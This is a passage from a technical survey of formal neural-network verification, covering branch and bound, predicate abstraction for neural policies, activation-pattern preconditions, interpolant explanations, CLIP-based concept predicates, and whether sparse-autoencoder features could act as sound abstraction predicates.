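In the network y = a − b, a cannot be active while b is inactive, and the same holds in any smaller input region. The tool in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* passes such facts to a SAT solver, a program that solves constraints on true-or-false variables. The solver can then rule out later subproblems or determine whether other neurons are active. With this tool, the verifier Marabou was 1.35 times as fast at finding the largest safe perturbation of an image, and 1.92 times as fast on queries that it solved by repeatedly dividing the input region.

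A split can compare the same neuron across two runs of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such splits to verify global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs to give similar outputs. Its tool, SABRE, splits on which run gives a neuron the larger weighted sum. On ACAS Xu, SABRE solved 67 queries that a method without splits could not, while two versions that used ordinary splits, each on one neuron in one run, solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary splits did better, solving 28 and 31 queries to SABRE's 23.

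SABRE is incomplete because its splits don't determine the exact difference between the two ReLU outputs. If the weighted sum is larger by D in one run than in the other, the output difference can still be anything from 0 to D.

### Is "this ReLU is active" a predicate?

"This ReLU is active" is a predicate in the same sense as `new = old`. It means that

w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ + β ≥ 0,

where u₁ to uₘ are the values in the preceding layer and β is the neuron's bias. The states that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The predicate needs no human meaning, and a verifier can read it directly from the weights. The work on learned conflicts uses it in exactly this way, with one Boolean variable for each neuron.

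In program verification, a new predicate may rule out a false alarm but leave the rest of the abstract model as coarse as before. Splitting on the sign of a ReLU neuron's input makes that neuron exactly linear for every input in each subproblem. Fixing the signs for all neurons is also always enough to settle a query, because the network is then linear, but there is no such guarantee for programs.

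This helps explain why branch and bound dominates the verification competition. The verifier already has a list of predicates, so it does not have to search for new ones, and each split adds only a linear condition, which suits fast bound computations on graphics processors. Branch and bound also does not need to label neurons as increasing or decreasing, duplicate them, or rely on similarities between them. Methods that merge neurons refine the network's structure by restoring merged neurons, but a restored neuron may still be unstable, in which case the back-end verifier has to relax and split it anyway.

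A single sign may still carry little information, and branch and bound compensates by examining many subproblems quickly. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB needed at most 4 branches for half the queries, so a few signs were enough for those, but the mean across all queries was above 50,000 branches.

The advantage also depends on ReLU having two straight pieces. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 method called GenBaB extends branch and bound to sigmoids and transformer attention layers. A sigmoid stays curved no matter how finely a verifier divides its range, so each split shrinks the gap without removing it, as in Pulina and Tacchella's original method.

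## Have predicates been used on neural networks already?

Researchers have used predicates on neural networks in at least four ways. Only one of them uses the full refinement loop known from software, and its predicates describe the system that the network controls rather than the network's neurons.

### Predicates about the controlled system

A network can serve as a policy for a planning problem, choosing one action in each state, such as which block to move next. A state consists of named variables with whole-number values. The policy is safe if it never leads from an allowed start state to an unsafe one. Safety depends on a sequence of decisions, while the verification queries considered so far involve a single run of the network.

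Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, extend predicate abstraction to such policies. Their predicates are linear constraints on the state variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. The abstract model has a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B under an action if some concrete state s meets four conditions:

- s belongs to A;
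- the rules of the problem permit the action in s;
- the action leads from s to a state in B;
- the network picks the action in s.

Only the last condition is new compared with programs. The tool passes all four conditions to an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. To save time, it also uses Marabou to solve an easier version in which the variables may take fractional values. If this version has no solution, the transition does not exist.

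Each test contains one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, which searches for unsafe paths of a given length, needs a copy for every step of the path.

In 2022 the researchers still chose the predicates by hand, and the running time depended heavily on how many they chose. Too few predicates made the solver calls slow because each abstract state covered a large region of inputs, while too many produced a huge number of abstract states. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised the manual choice and the need for a formal model of the planning problem. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the manual step with a CEGAR loop that starts with no predicates.

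Their loop has to handle a kind of spurious counterexample that comes from the network's decisions. Suppose a truck with five packages waits at a bridge that can bear three. The network picks "unload", which removes two packages, when the load is 5, and "cross" when it is lower. The policy is safe from this start, because the truck unloads to 3 before crossing. But if the abstract model tracks only the truck's position and whether the load is at least 4, the start state shares an abstract state with a load of 4, where the network would cross, so the model allows an overloaded crossing. The problem's rules permit the truck to cross with five packages, so checking the path against them does not expose the error. The tool has to run the network on the start state to find that it picks "unload".

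Vinzent and colleagues offer two ways to refine the model in such cases. Witness splitting compares the real state on the path (load 5) with the state that justified the abstract transition (load 4) and adds a predicate that separates them, here "load > 4". Concretization exclusion separates the real state from every other state by adding "load ≤ 4" and "load ≥ 6", plus a similar pair for each other variable. With either method, the tool proves the truck's policy safe in the next round. If the network chooses a different action from the one on the path only at a later step, the tool also traces the new predicates back through the earlier actions, much as BLAST worked backwards through the locking loop.

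Every refinement separates at least two concrete states that the model had merged. The number of states is finite, so the loop must end with a proof or a real unsafe path.

The experiments covered 27 policies for block-stacking, sliding-tile and transport problems, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found unsafe paths for 6 and left 7 undecided. The easiest proof took 9 seconds and 19 predicates, and the hardest took almost 12 hours and 128 predicates. With concretization exclusion instead of witness splitting, the tool solved three fewer policies. It solved seven fewer when it did not first explore the abstract states that most resemble an unsafe one.

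The researchers also compared their tool with nuXmv, a general model checker, by translating the policies into its input language and running six of its algorithms. None proved any policy safe. The best nuXmv algorithm was 10 to 22 times as fast as the new tool on three of the six unsafe policies, and the new tool was 11 to 189 times as fast on the other three. But nuXmv has no special support for networks and treats each neuron as one more either-or constraint. The comparison shows that ordinary CEGAR tools cannot handle even small networks, but it does not show how the method compares with other tools built for networks.

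Each predicate compares a single variable with a constant, so the predicates only approximate the boundary where the network's decision changes. A follow-up by Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, is about choosing predicates to suit the policy.

### Activation patterns as preconditions

Branch and bound uses the sign of one neuron's weighted sum as a predicate. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) combines many such signs into a pattern that can serve as a precondition for a given output. The pattern requires some neurons to be on (positive) and others off (zero), and leaves the rest free. It is a valid precondition if every input that satisfies it produces that output.

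Their example has two inputs and two hidden layers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

g₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂), g₂ = ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)

The class is 1 if g₁ > g₂. If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then g₁ = 0.5h₁ is positive and g₂ is zero, so the class is always 1. The inputs with this pattern are those where x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and they form a convex region.

A pattern always describes a convex region of the input space if, for each neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that neuron. Such regions are easy to interpret but often contain few inputs. A pattern at a single later layer, such as "g₁ on, g₂ off", can cover many convex regions.

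To find such layer patterns, Gopinath and colleagues record which neurons are on for a large set of inputs and train a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, which the verifier Reluplex tries to prove. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, the tool strengthens the pattern by fixing every neuron in the layer that has the same status on all the recorded inputs matching the pattern. If that fails too, it makes one last attempt with the whole layer fixed to match one input. This is refinement in a limited sense, because it narrows the claim without changing the model of the network.

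The patterns can also split a proof in two, as interpolants do for programs. To prove that input condition A guarantees output condition B, the tool looks for a pattern σ at a middle layer and proves that A implies σ and that σ implies B. On one ACAS Xu property, this took 7 minutes, while Reluplex alone took 31. Learning patterns for the whole network took another 4.5 minutes.

But σ implied B only after the tool had fixed 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer. This fits the expectation that a fact inside a network will be long if it is sufficient to settle a property. For two harder properties, no single pattern covered all the relevant training inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues divided the input region into many parts and checked them in parallel. Reluplex alone had timed out after 12 hours on one of these proofs, while the longest parallel job took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Patterns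 would also save little time today, because α,β-CROWN verifies an average ACAS Xu property in seconds.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which also allows thresholds other than zero and uses Marabou for proofs. The tool checks a rule only inside a box that encloses the matching training inputs and their values at the chosen layer. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the box, eventually to a single input, where the proof cannot fail but has very little value.

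Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The rule concerns a layer of ten neurons, which appear to hold the scores for the ten digits. Its precondition requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the scores for eight other digits to be below 1,800, so it already contains most of the prediction. For a rule at the preceding layer, which has 32 neurons, Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong digits in 20 minutes and timed out on the other three.

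For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, Gopinath and colleagues tested the rules only on data. A rule for correct classification was right on every training image it covered but on only 67% of the test images.

### Interpolants from proofs about networks

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) computes true interpolants from networks to explain their classifications. The method starts with an input that the network assigns to class c. Formula A fixes every input feature to its value in that input. Formula B describes the network and requires the output to be a class other than c. The two formulas contradict each other, and the input features are the only variables they share. An interpolant is therefore a condition on the inputs that the starting input satisfies and that guarantees class c.

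In the small network above, the input (1, −1) has class 1. One interpolant is "x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0". It covers more inputs than the activation pattern did, including (1, 0), where h₂ is on. An interpolant can therefore cover inputs with different activation patterns. It can also relate two features. For example, the method found a relation between age and cholesterol in a classifier for heart-attack risk.

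The guarantee comes from the solver's proof and needs no further check. The next table shows the average size and time for one of the five interpolation algorithms tested. This algorithm generally gives fairly large regions.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Inequalities in the interpolant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 46 | 0.30 s |
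| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.42 s |

The results depend heavily on the algorithm. One algorithm returned only the starting input, and another produced more than 67,000 inequalities on MNIST. Removing every unnecessary inequality shortened the formulas for heart-attack risk from 51 inequalities to between 4 and 6, but took 8 to 17 seconds. It timed out on the other two networks. The time also rose steeply with more hidden layers, probably because the solver isn't optimised for networks.

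Interpolants are less useful for refinement in a single network query than in software verification. For programs, an interpolant from one impossible path often rules out many others, such as further iterations of the same loop. For a network, suppose a tool splits the query at a hidden layer, with the input condition and the early layers in A and the later layers and the forbidden output in B. An interpolant exists only if A and B contradict each other, but in that case the solver has already proved that the property holds.

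A tool could instead compute an interpolant from each spurious counterexample. A would fix the input to the counterexample, and B would contain the original network and the forbidden output. The interpolant would describe a region of inputs on which the original network satisfies the property, and the tool could exclude that region from the next query on the abstract network. Excluding it would be sound, and A would have the same form as in Labbaf and colleagues' explanations. But the loop might never end if each region were tiny, and the abstract network would remain just as coarse outside the excluded regions. An interpolant over hidden neurons could make the abstract network itself more precise, but it would refer to concrete neurons that merging has removed.

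Interpolants look more useful where one proof applies to many queries. Gopinath and colleagues note that once they have proved that σ implies the output condition B, they can reuse the proof for any other property with that output condition. FANC's templates work similarly. Policies may be the best case, because a policy runs the same network at every step, like the body of a loop.

Labbaf and colleagues plan to study how decisions develop across the hidden layers. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) already defines its interpolants over hidden activations, but it uses statistical instead of logical inference, so they do not prove that anything holds for all inputs.

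### Concepts read off by a second model

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) attaches human concepts to a hidden layer and defines predicates that compare two concepts. For example, "wheels > ears" means that the network's internal representation of an image is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". One can then require "wheels > ears" to hold whenever the network classifies an image as a truck.

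The concepts get their meaning from CLIP, which has two encoders, one for images and one for captions, trained to give an image and its caption nearby vectors. To represent "metallic", Mangal and colleagues average the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They analyse ResNet18, an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 512 values. They fit a linear map with an offset, z = Mw + d, from these values w to an approximation z of CLIP's vector for the same image.

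If q₁ and q₂ are the vectors for two concepts, the first is stronger when the angle between z and q₁ is smaller than the angle between z and q₂. The length of z cancels from the comparison, which leaves

z · (q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖) > 0.

Since z depends linearly on w, this is a linear inequality in the 512 values. "Wheels > ears" is therefore a half-space, like "this ReLU is active", but its direction comes from captions rather than from a ReLU's weights.

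The part of ResNet18 after this layer is also linear, so a solver can check each specification within a few seconds. It searches for values of w that give "truck" the highest score but violate "wheels > ears". The search covers only a box around the values the network produced on real images of the class, because most points outside the box don't correspond to any meaningful image.

Such a proof depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that CLIP's vectors match what people mean by the words. Mangal and colleagues tested this on images of ten classes with 18 annotated attributes. For trucks, the expected comparisons usually held, except those involving the concept "text".

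The map between the two models must also be accurate, but it explains only about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors on test images. CLIP classified one picture of a plane correctly from the image itself, but as "ship" from ResNet18's values passed through the map. ResNet18 had also classified it as "ship", so the map may have correctly transferred the network's mistake, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the error came from the map or the network.

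The proof also does not cover the layers that turn pixels into w. It covers every point in the box, including points that no image produces, but no image whose values fall outside it. Even within the box, a proved specification shows only that two linear readings of the same 512 values agree. The network might recognise trucks by their background and still satisfy "wheels > ears" if that background and wheels usually occur together.

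These weaknesses matter less for debugging. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same predicates to detect misclassified and manipulated images while the network runs, with about 80% accuracy. That accuracy can be useful for a warning system but is far from a guarantee.

### Where the predicates have meaning

| Predicates about | Example | Source of meaning | Use |
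|---|---|---|---|
| State of the controlled system | load > 4 | Variables of the planning problem | Refining an abstract model |
| Network inputs | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | Input features | Explaining a classification |
| Signs of hidden neurons | h₁ on, h₂ off | None needed | Preconditions and splitting proofs |
| Last hidden layer | wheels > ears | Captions, through CLIP | Specifying and debugging |

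Policy predicate abstraction and space explanations keep their predicates at the boundary of the network, where the variables already have names. These predicates do not make the network smaller, so the solver still has to reason about all the hidden neurons each time. This may be why the policies had at most 128 hidden neurons and why the time to compute explanations grew so quickly with depth.

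Activation patterns and concept predicates both apply to hidden layers. Activation patterns support proofs, but a pattern may need to fix the states of almost all the neurons in a layer. Concept predicates are short and readable, but a second model defines their meaning, and proofs about them cover only the last part of the network. None of this work uses predicates on hidden layers to build an abstract network and refine it after a false alarm.

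## Could sparse-autoencoder features serve as abstraction predicates?

Features from a sparse autoencoder might give shorter predicates than activation patterns do. They come from the network's own activations, unlike concepts taken from CLIP, and people can often describe what a feature responds to. A verifier could keep the network as it is and split queries on whether a feature is active, or replace the activations with a sum of features. No published verifier seems to do either, so the arguments for and against rely on reasoning and related experiments.

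### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of another network. Let h be the vector of values at one hidden layer. The SAE writes it as

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + e.

The directions dᵢ and the bias b are the same for every input. The strengths fᵢ depend on the input and are never negative, and e is the remaining error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes many more directions than neurons, with only a few directions having nonzero strength for any one input. Researchers use this decomposition because networks seem to represent more quantities than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

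For example, an SAE for two neurons could have the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0. If h = (1.3, 1.5), the SAE could give the third feature a strength of 2 and the others 0. The reconstruction is then (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.1, −0.1).

An encoder computes the strengths. In the simplest version,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + βᵢ),

where training determines the weights wᵢ and the bias βᵢ. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A top-k SAE computes the same scores but keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold.

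Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases.

### Why any feature gives a sound predicate

Suppose a verifier chooses a few features at one hidden layer and builds an abstract model that records only which of them are active. The model includes a combination of active and inactive features unless the verifier can prove that no allowed input produces it. It also includes a transition from a combination to a forbidden output unless the verifier can prove that no activation vector with that combination leads to such an output.

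Any counterexample in the real network therefore also appears in the abstract model, so any property proved for the model also holds for the network. The same is true of Graf and Saidi's models of programs.

The proof's soundness does not depend on what the features mean. If someone labels a feature "wheels" and it actually responds to round shapes, the proof is still valid. A poor choice of features makes the abstract model coarser and causes more false alarms, so interpretability can affect precision, for instance by helping a person choose relevant features.

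Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a related result. For any set A of activations, let F be the set of features that are active on all of A. The region where every feature in F is active is the smallest region containing A that one can describe by listing active features. They apply this to data points, whereas a verifier would need A to include every activation that an allowed input can produce.

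### Features as half-spaces

With a ReLU encoder, feature i is active when wᵢ·h + βᵢ > 0. The activations that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, as do those that satisfy "this ReLU is active" or "wheels > ears". A JumpReLU feature also gives a half-space, with its boundary shifted by the threshold.

Leading verifiers can already use such conditions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that an ordinary bound computation cannot use the condition that a split adds, because it bounds each neuron separately. α,β-CROWN solves this problem with a multiplier, β. If z ≥ 0 on one side of a split, then y ≤ y + βz there for any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on y + βz is also an upper bound on y. The verifier tunes β to make this bound as low as possible.

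The same method would work for a feature. Suppose y = h₁ − h₂, both values lie between 0 and 1, and a feature has the score z = h₂ − h₁. The ranges alone give an upper bound of 1 on y. On the side where the feature is active, setting β = 1 gives y + z = 0, so y is at most 0. The feature compares two neurons directly, which is useful when the output depends on their difference.

Top-k encoders do not generally give a half-space, because whether a feature is active also depends on the scores of all the others. Zhang and colleagues note that the region where a feature is active can consist of several pieces and need not be convex. According to *SplInterp* (2025), the inputs that share a given set of active features form a convex polyhedron, but describing it takes one inequality for each pair of an active and an inactive feature. For an SAE with 131,072 features, 64 of them active, that is about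 8.4 million inequalities for a single set. A verifier could use the sign of the feature's score instead, which again gives a half-space. But the score can be positive on inputs where the top-k rule sets the feature to zero, so the feature's description may not fit those inputs.

### What a feature split cannot do

Unlike a ReLU case split, a feature split makes no neuron of the original network linear. Even if the verifier fixes the sign of every feature's score, the ReLUs before and after h may be unstable, and the bounds may remain too loose.

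The toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) shows this, with x between −1 and 2 and forbidden outputs y > 3. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). A feature with the score h₁ − h₂ is active exactly when x is positive, which seems to be the predicate the proof needs, but the proof fails if the verifier keeps only the neurons' ranges, 0 to 2 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂. The condition h₁ > h₂ still permits h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the upper bound on y on the active side is still 4.

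A case split on the first neuron succeeds because it restricts x itself. To get the same benefit from a split on the feature, the verifier would have to work backwards from h₁ > h₂ to x > 0.

The verifier can regain completeness by making a limited number of feature splits and then splitting ReLUs as usual. Each feature split doubles the number of subproblems unless the verifier can rule out one side, so a feature split is worthwhile only if it saves more ReLU splits than it adds.

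SAE features might make the intermediate fact in a proof shorter. When Gopinath and colleagues split an ACAS Xu proof at a hidden layer, their pattern had to fix 48 of 50 neurons. If the network has learned to compute quantities that matter for the output, and an SAE finds them, a condition on three or four features might be enough.

A single condition of this kind can work only for some arrangements of points. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite set of active ReLU features can separate a set of points from the rest only if the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, includes none of the other points or their limits. In a proof, the points to keep are the activations that allowed inputs produce, and the points to exclude are those that lead to a forbidden output. If a forbidden point lies between two allowed ones, no list of active features can exclude it while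 keeping both, so the verifier has to treat the two allowed points as separate cases. The theorem also applies to freely chosen features, whereas a trained SAE provides a fixed list.

### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

The other proposal replaces h with its reconstruction b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ. A proof about the resulting network applies to the original only if it also bounds the effect of e for every allowed input.

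Suppose the output v·h must stay below 2, where the reading direction v has length 4. The verifier has proved that the bias and the features together contribute at most 1.5. The error e contributes v·e, which is at most 4 times the length of e.

| Length of e | Largest contribution of e | Bound on the output | Below 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, typical on data | 0.4 | 1.9 | yes |
| 0.3, worst case | 1.2 | 2.7 | no |

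The property appears to hold at the typical error, but a proof has to use the worst-case error of 0.3, and at that value it fails. For the proof to succeed, the length of e would have to stay below 0.125. DeepAbstract's ε had the same gap between what holds on samples and what can be proved.

The bound of 1.2 is pessimistic, because v·e reaches it only if e points exactly along v. A verifier could bound v·e directly. With a ReLU encoder, e is a piecewise-linear function of h, so existing tools can handle it in principle. If v·e never exceeds 0.4, the proof succeeds even if e is sometimes 0.3 long. But this query must include the SAE, which may have far more ReLUs than the network being verified.

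Replacing h saves work only if few features can be active on the allowed inputs. In that case, the later layers receive a combination of a few known directions, supplied by the features, plus a small error. This is similar to the zonotopes that VeryDiff uses, but the verifier would need a proved range for each feature's strength.

The errors also have structure that a tool could use. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that one linear function of h predicts a large fraction of the error vector and another accurately predicts its length. A tool could add the predictable part to the abstract model and bound only the remainder. This would probably shrink the typical error, but the remainder still needs a worst-case bound, and the added part depends on all of h, so the model is no longer a short sum. The same paper finds that the errors of small SAEs predict the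 length of large SAEs' errors on each token, so inputs that a small SAE reconstructs badly tend to be difficult for a large one too.

### Bounding the average effect of the error

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, come closest to the second proposal, although they bound a language model's average loss and not its worst output. They replace the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and run the remaining layers unchanged. The original model's average loss is then at most the sum of three terms:

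- the loss of the model with reconstructed activations;
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes;
- a penalty for inputs that need features outside a pool collected beforehand.

They estimate each term on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error. The table gives results in bits per token for Llama-3-8B, a language model with 32 layers. The model's own loss is 5.29, and guessing uniformly among all tokens gives 16.97. The last column is the bound with unlimited data, which has no sampling margin.

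| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Same top prediction as the original | Bound with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layers 4 to 16, the bound is worse than uniform guessing however much data one collects. Late layers do better because their reconstructions are more accurate and the remaining layers amplify the errors less. In GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, the bound depends much less on the layer.

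Part of the damage may come from the test itself. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep only the largest feature strengths for every SAE, even those trained with a different rule, which could make some reconstructions worse than usual.

Even at layer 30, the modified model's top prediction differs from the original's on a third of the tokens. An average bound can still hold despite these differences, but a bound for every allowed input would have to account for those tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that bounding the original model's loss directly gives a tighter result. They use the SAE to test how much of the model's behaviour it preserves, not to make the bound easier to compute.

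Their pool of features is also barely smaller than the full dictionary. At layer 30, it contains 99.7% of the 131,072 features, because ordinary text uses almost all of them. A verification query about small changes to one input would presumably need far fewer, but nobody has measured how many.

### Compact proofs and the cost of unexplained noise

Researchers have already turned human explanations of a network into worst-case proofs, though without SAEs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no other nonlinear layer. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number dominates the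 output.

They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. If the model is right on the relevant inputs of this kind, then by a convexity argument it is also right on the others. The shortest proofs avoid checking even this smaller set by assuming the worst value for each part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

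| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| No loop over triples | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from differences | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Attention matrix also simplified, in the cheapest way | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The first shortening reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five points. The next reduces it by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

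In the experiment in the fourth row, a better approximation doubled the proved accuracy without extra work. Suppose a proof has to bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below. Minimising the two terms separately may use different values of y, which can make the bound far too low. If g depends mainly on y, the better approximation moves g's average over z into the first term and bounds only the small remaining difference separately.

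Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. One explanation treats the matrix that determines attention as having a single direction. The more closely a trained model fit this explanation, the higher its proved accuracy tended to be.

The main obstacle was noise that the explanation did not cover. The attention matrix is a product of several others, and its main component is about 620 times as large as the next, so approximating the matrix by that component alone causes little error. But approximating each factor separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way gave an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

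An abstraction that used SAEs at several layers would have the same problem. Suppose three layers each have an error of up to 0.3, and each later step, including the final reading, can multiply a difference by up to four. The combined bound is 0.3 · (64 + 16 + 4) = 25.2, although the real effect might be tiny. Using an SAE at only one layer avoids this build-up, and so does the first proposal, because it never discards e.

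Later work extends compact proofs to new components. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a ReLU layer helps a small network add numbers on a clock face, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Earlier analyses had treated that layer as a black box. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight bound and a short proof. All of this work concerns small models trained on artificial tasks.

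### Abstract states that match most of the time

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) connects explanations to program analysis more directly. It treats an explanation as a program that runs alongside the network, with a function α that translates activations into symbols and a function γ that translates symbols back. Its axioms require that the network's translated activations match the explanation's symbols after each step, and that replacing part of the network with the corresponding part of the explanation leaves the output unchanged. Both conditions must hold for each step alone and for all steps up to that point, because small errors can add up.

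They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. The first layer collects the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular variable assignments make true, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if at least one of them is active. The function α records whether each neuron's activation exceeds 0.5, so the abstract state is a list of 34 predicates.

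Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. One uses decision trees, and the other, which is simpler, describes a neuron only as responding to any of several assignments. The table gives upper limits, at 95% confidence, on how often each description fails on random formulas.

| Description of the neurons | List of 34 predicates is wrong | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
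| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Any of several assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The simpler description predicts the neurons less accurately but the answer more accurately, so a predicate can be inaccurate about a network's neurons and still help predict its output.

These are not sound abstractions, because the axioms allow exceptions. The description of the first layer, for example, matched every formula in the test set, but its failure rate could still be about 1 in 27,000. To use the 34 predicates in a proof, a verifier would have to add every combination that the network can produce but the description leaves out. With those additions, the description might allow wrong answers that the network never gives.

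### Circuits with proofs

Verifiers can provide the missing guarantee for small networks. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour on its own, while everything outside it is fixed at a value such as zero. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ throughout an input region. They remove components from the circuit one at a time for as long as the proof succeeds.

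The usual method checks the difference only on sampled inputs. The next table compares it with the new method. "Holds" means that the circuit stays within δ on the whole region, which the new method guarantees by construction. TaxiNet is a dataset of images for guiding aircraft on the ground.

| Images | Holds, sampled | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
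| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, so a few extra components were enough to cover the whole region. But even on the best dataset, fewer than half of the sampled circuits held throughout the region. Explanations tested only on data may therefore need changes before they can support a proof.

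Hadad and colleagues also prove a stronger property, which lets the components outside the circuit take any values the network produces on the region. Proving it took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10. The property is similar to the bound SAE reconstructions need, because it covers the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

A proved circuit can serve as a sound abstraction by the ε argument for pruned networks, because N(x) ≤ C(x) + δ on the whole region, where C is the circuit's output. Hadad and colleagues do not use their circuits this way. As with pruning, doing so would probably be worthwhile only if one bound could be reused for many queries. Their components are neurons and convolutional filters, not SAE features. They also acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

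### Are the features really in the network?

An SAE's features depend partly on chance, unlike a lock variable, which is in the program whichever tool reads it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found the same instability in three language models, at several layers and with several kinds of SAE.

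The features an SAE finds also depend on how many it has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show that smaller SAEs miss some information that larger ones capture. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE and found that the large SAE's features often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. So no size of SAE gives a complete list of basic units.

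Hindupur and colleagues argue that each type of encoder can find only concepts arranged in a certain way. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can find concepts that a flat boundary separates. Top-k encoders can handle some curved boundaries, but they use the same number of features for every input, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others. Days of the week, for instance, appear to lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions.

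The newest negative results support the same conclusion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy and features that mix several meanings.

None of this affects the soundness of a feature split. A verifier needs only one fixed dictionary, and two SAEs with different features would give two sets of valid predicates. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful decomposition rather than the list the model "truly" uses, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE's size to suit the task. Refinement could even benefit from using several sizes, starting with a small dictionary and moving to a larger one if the first fails.

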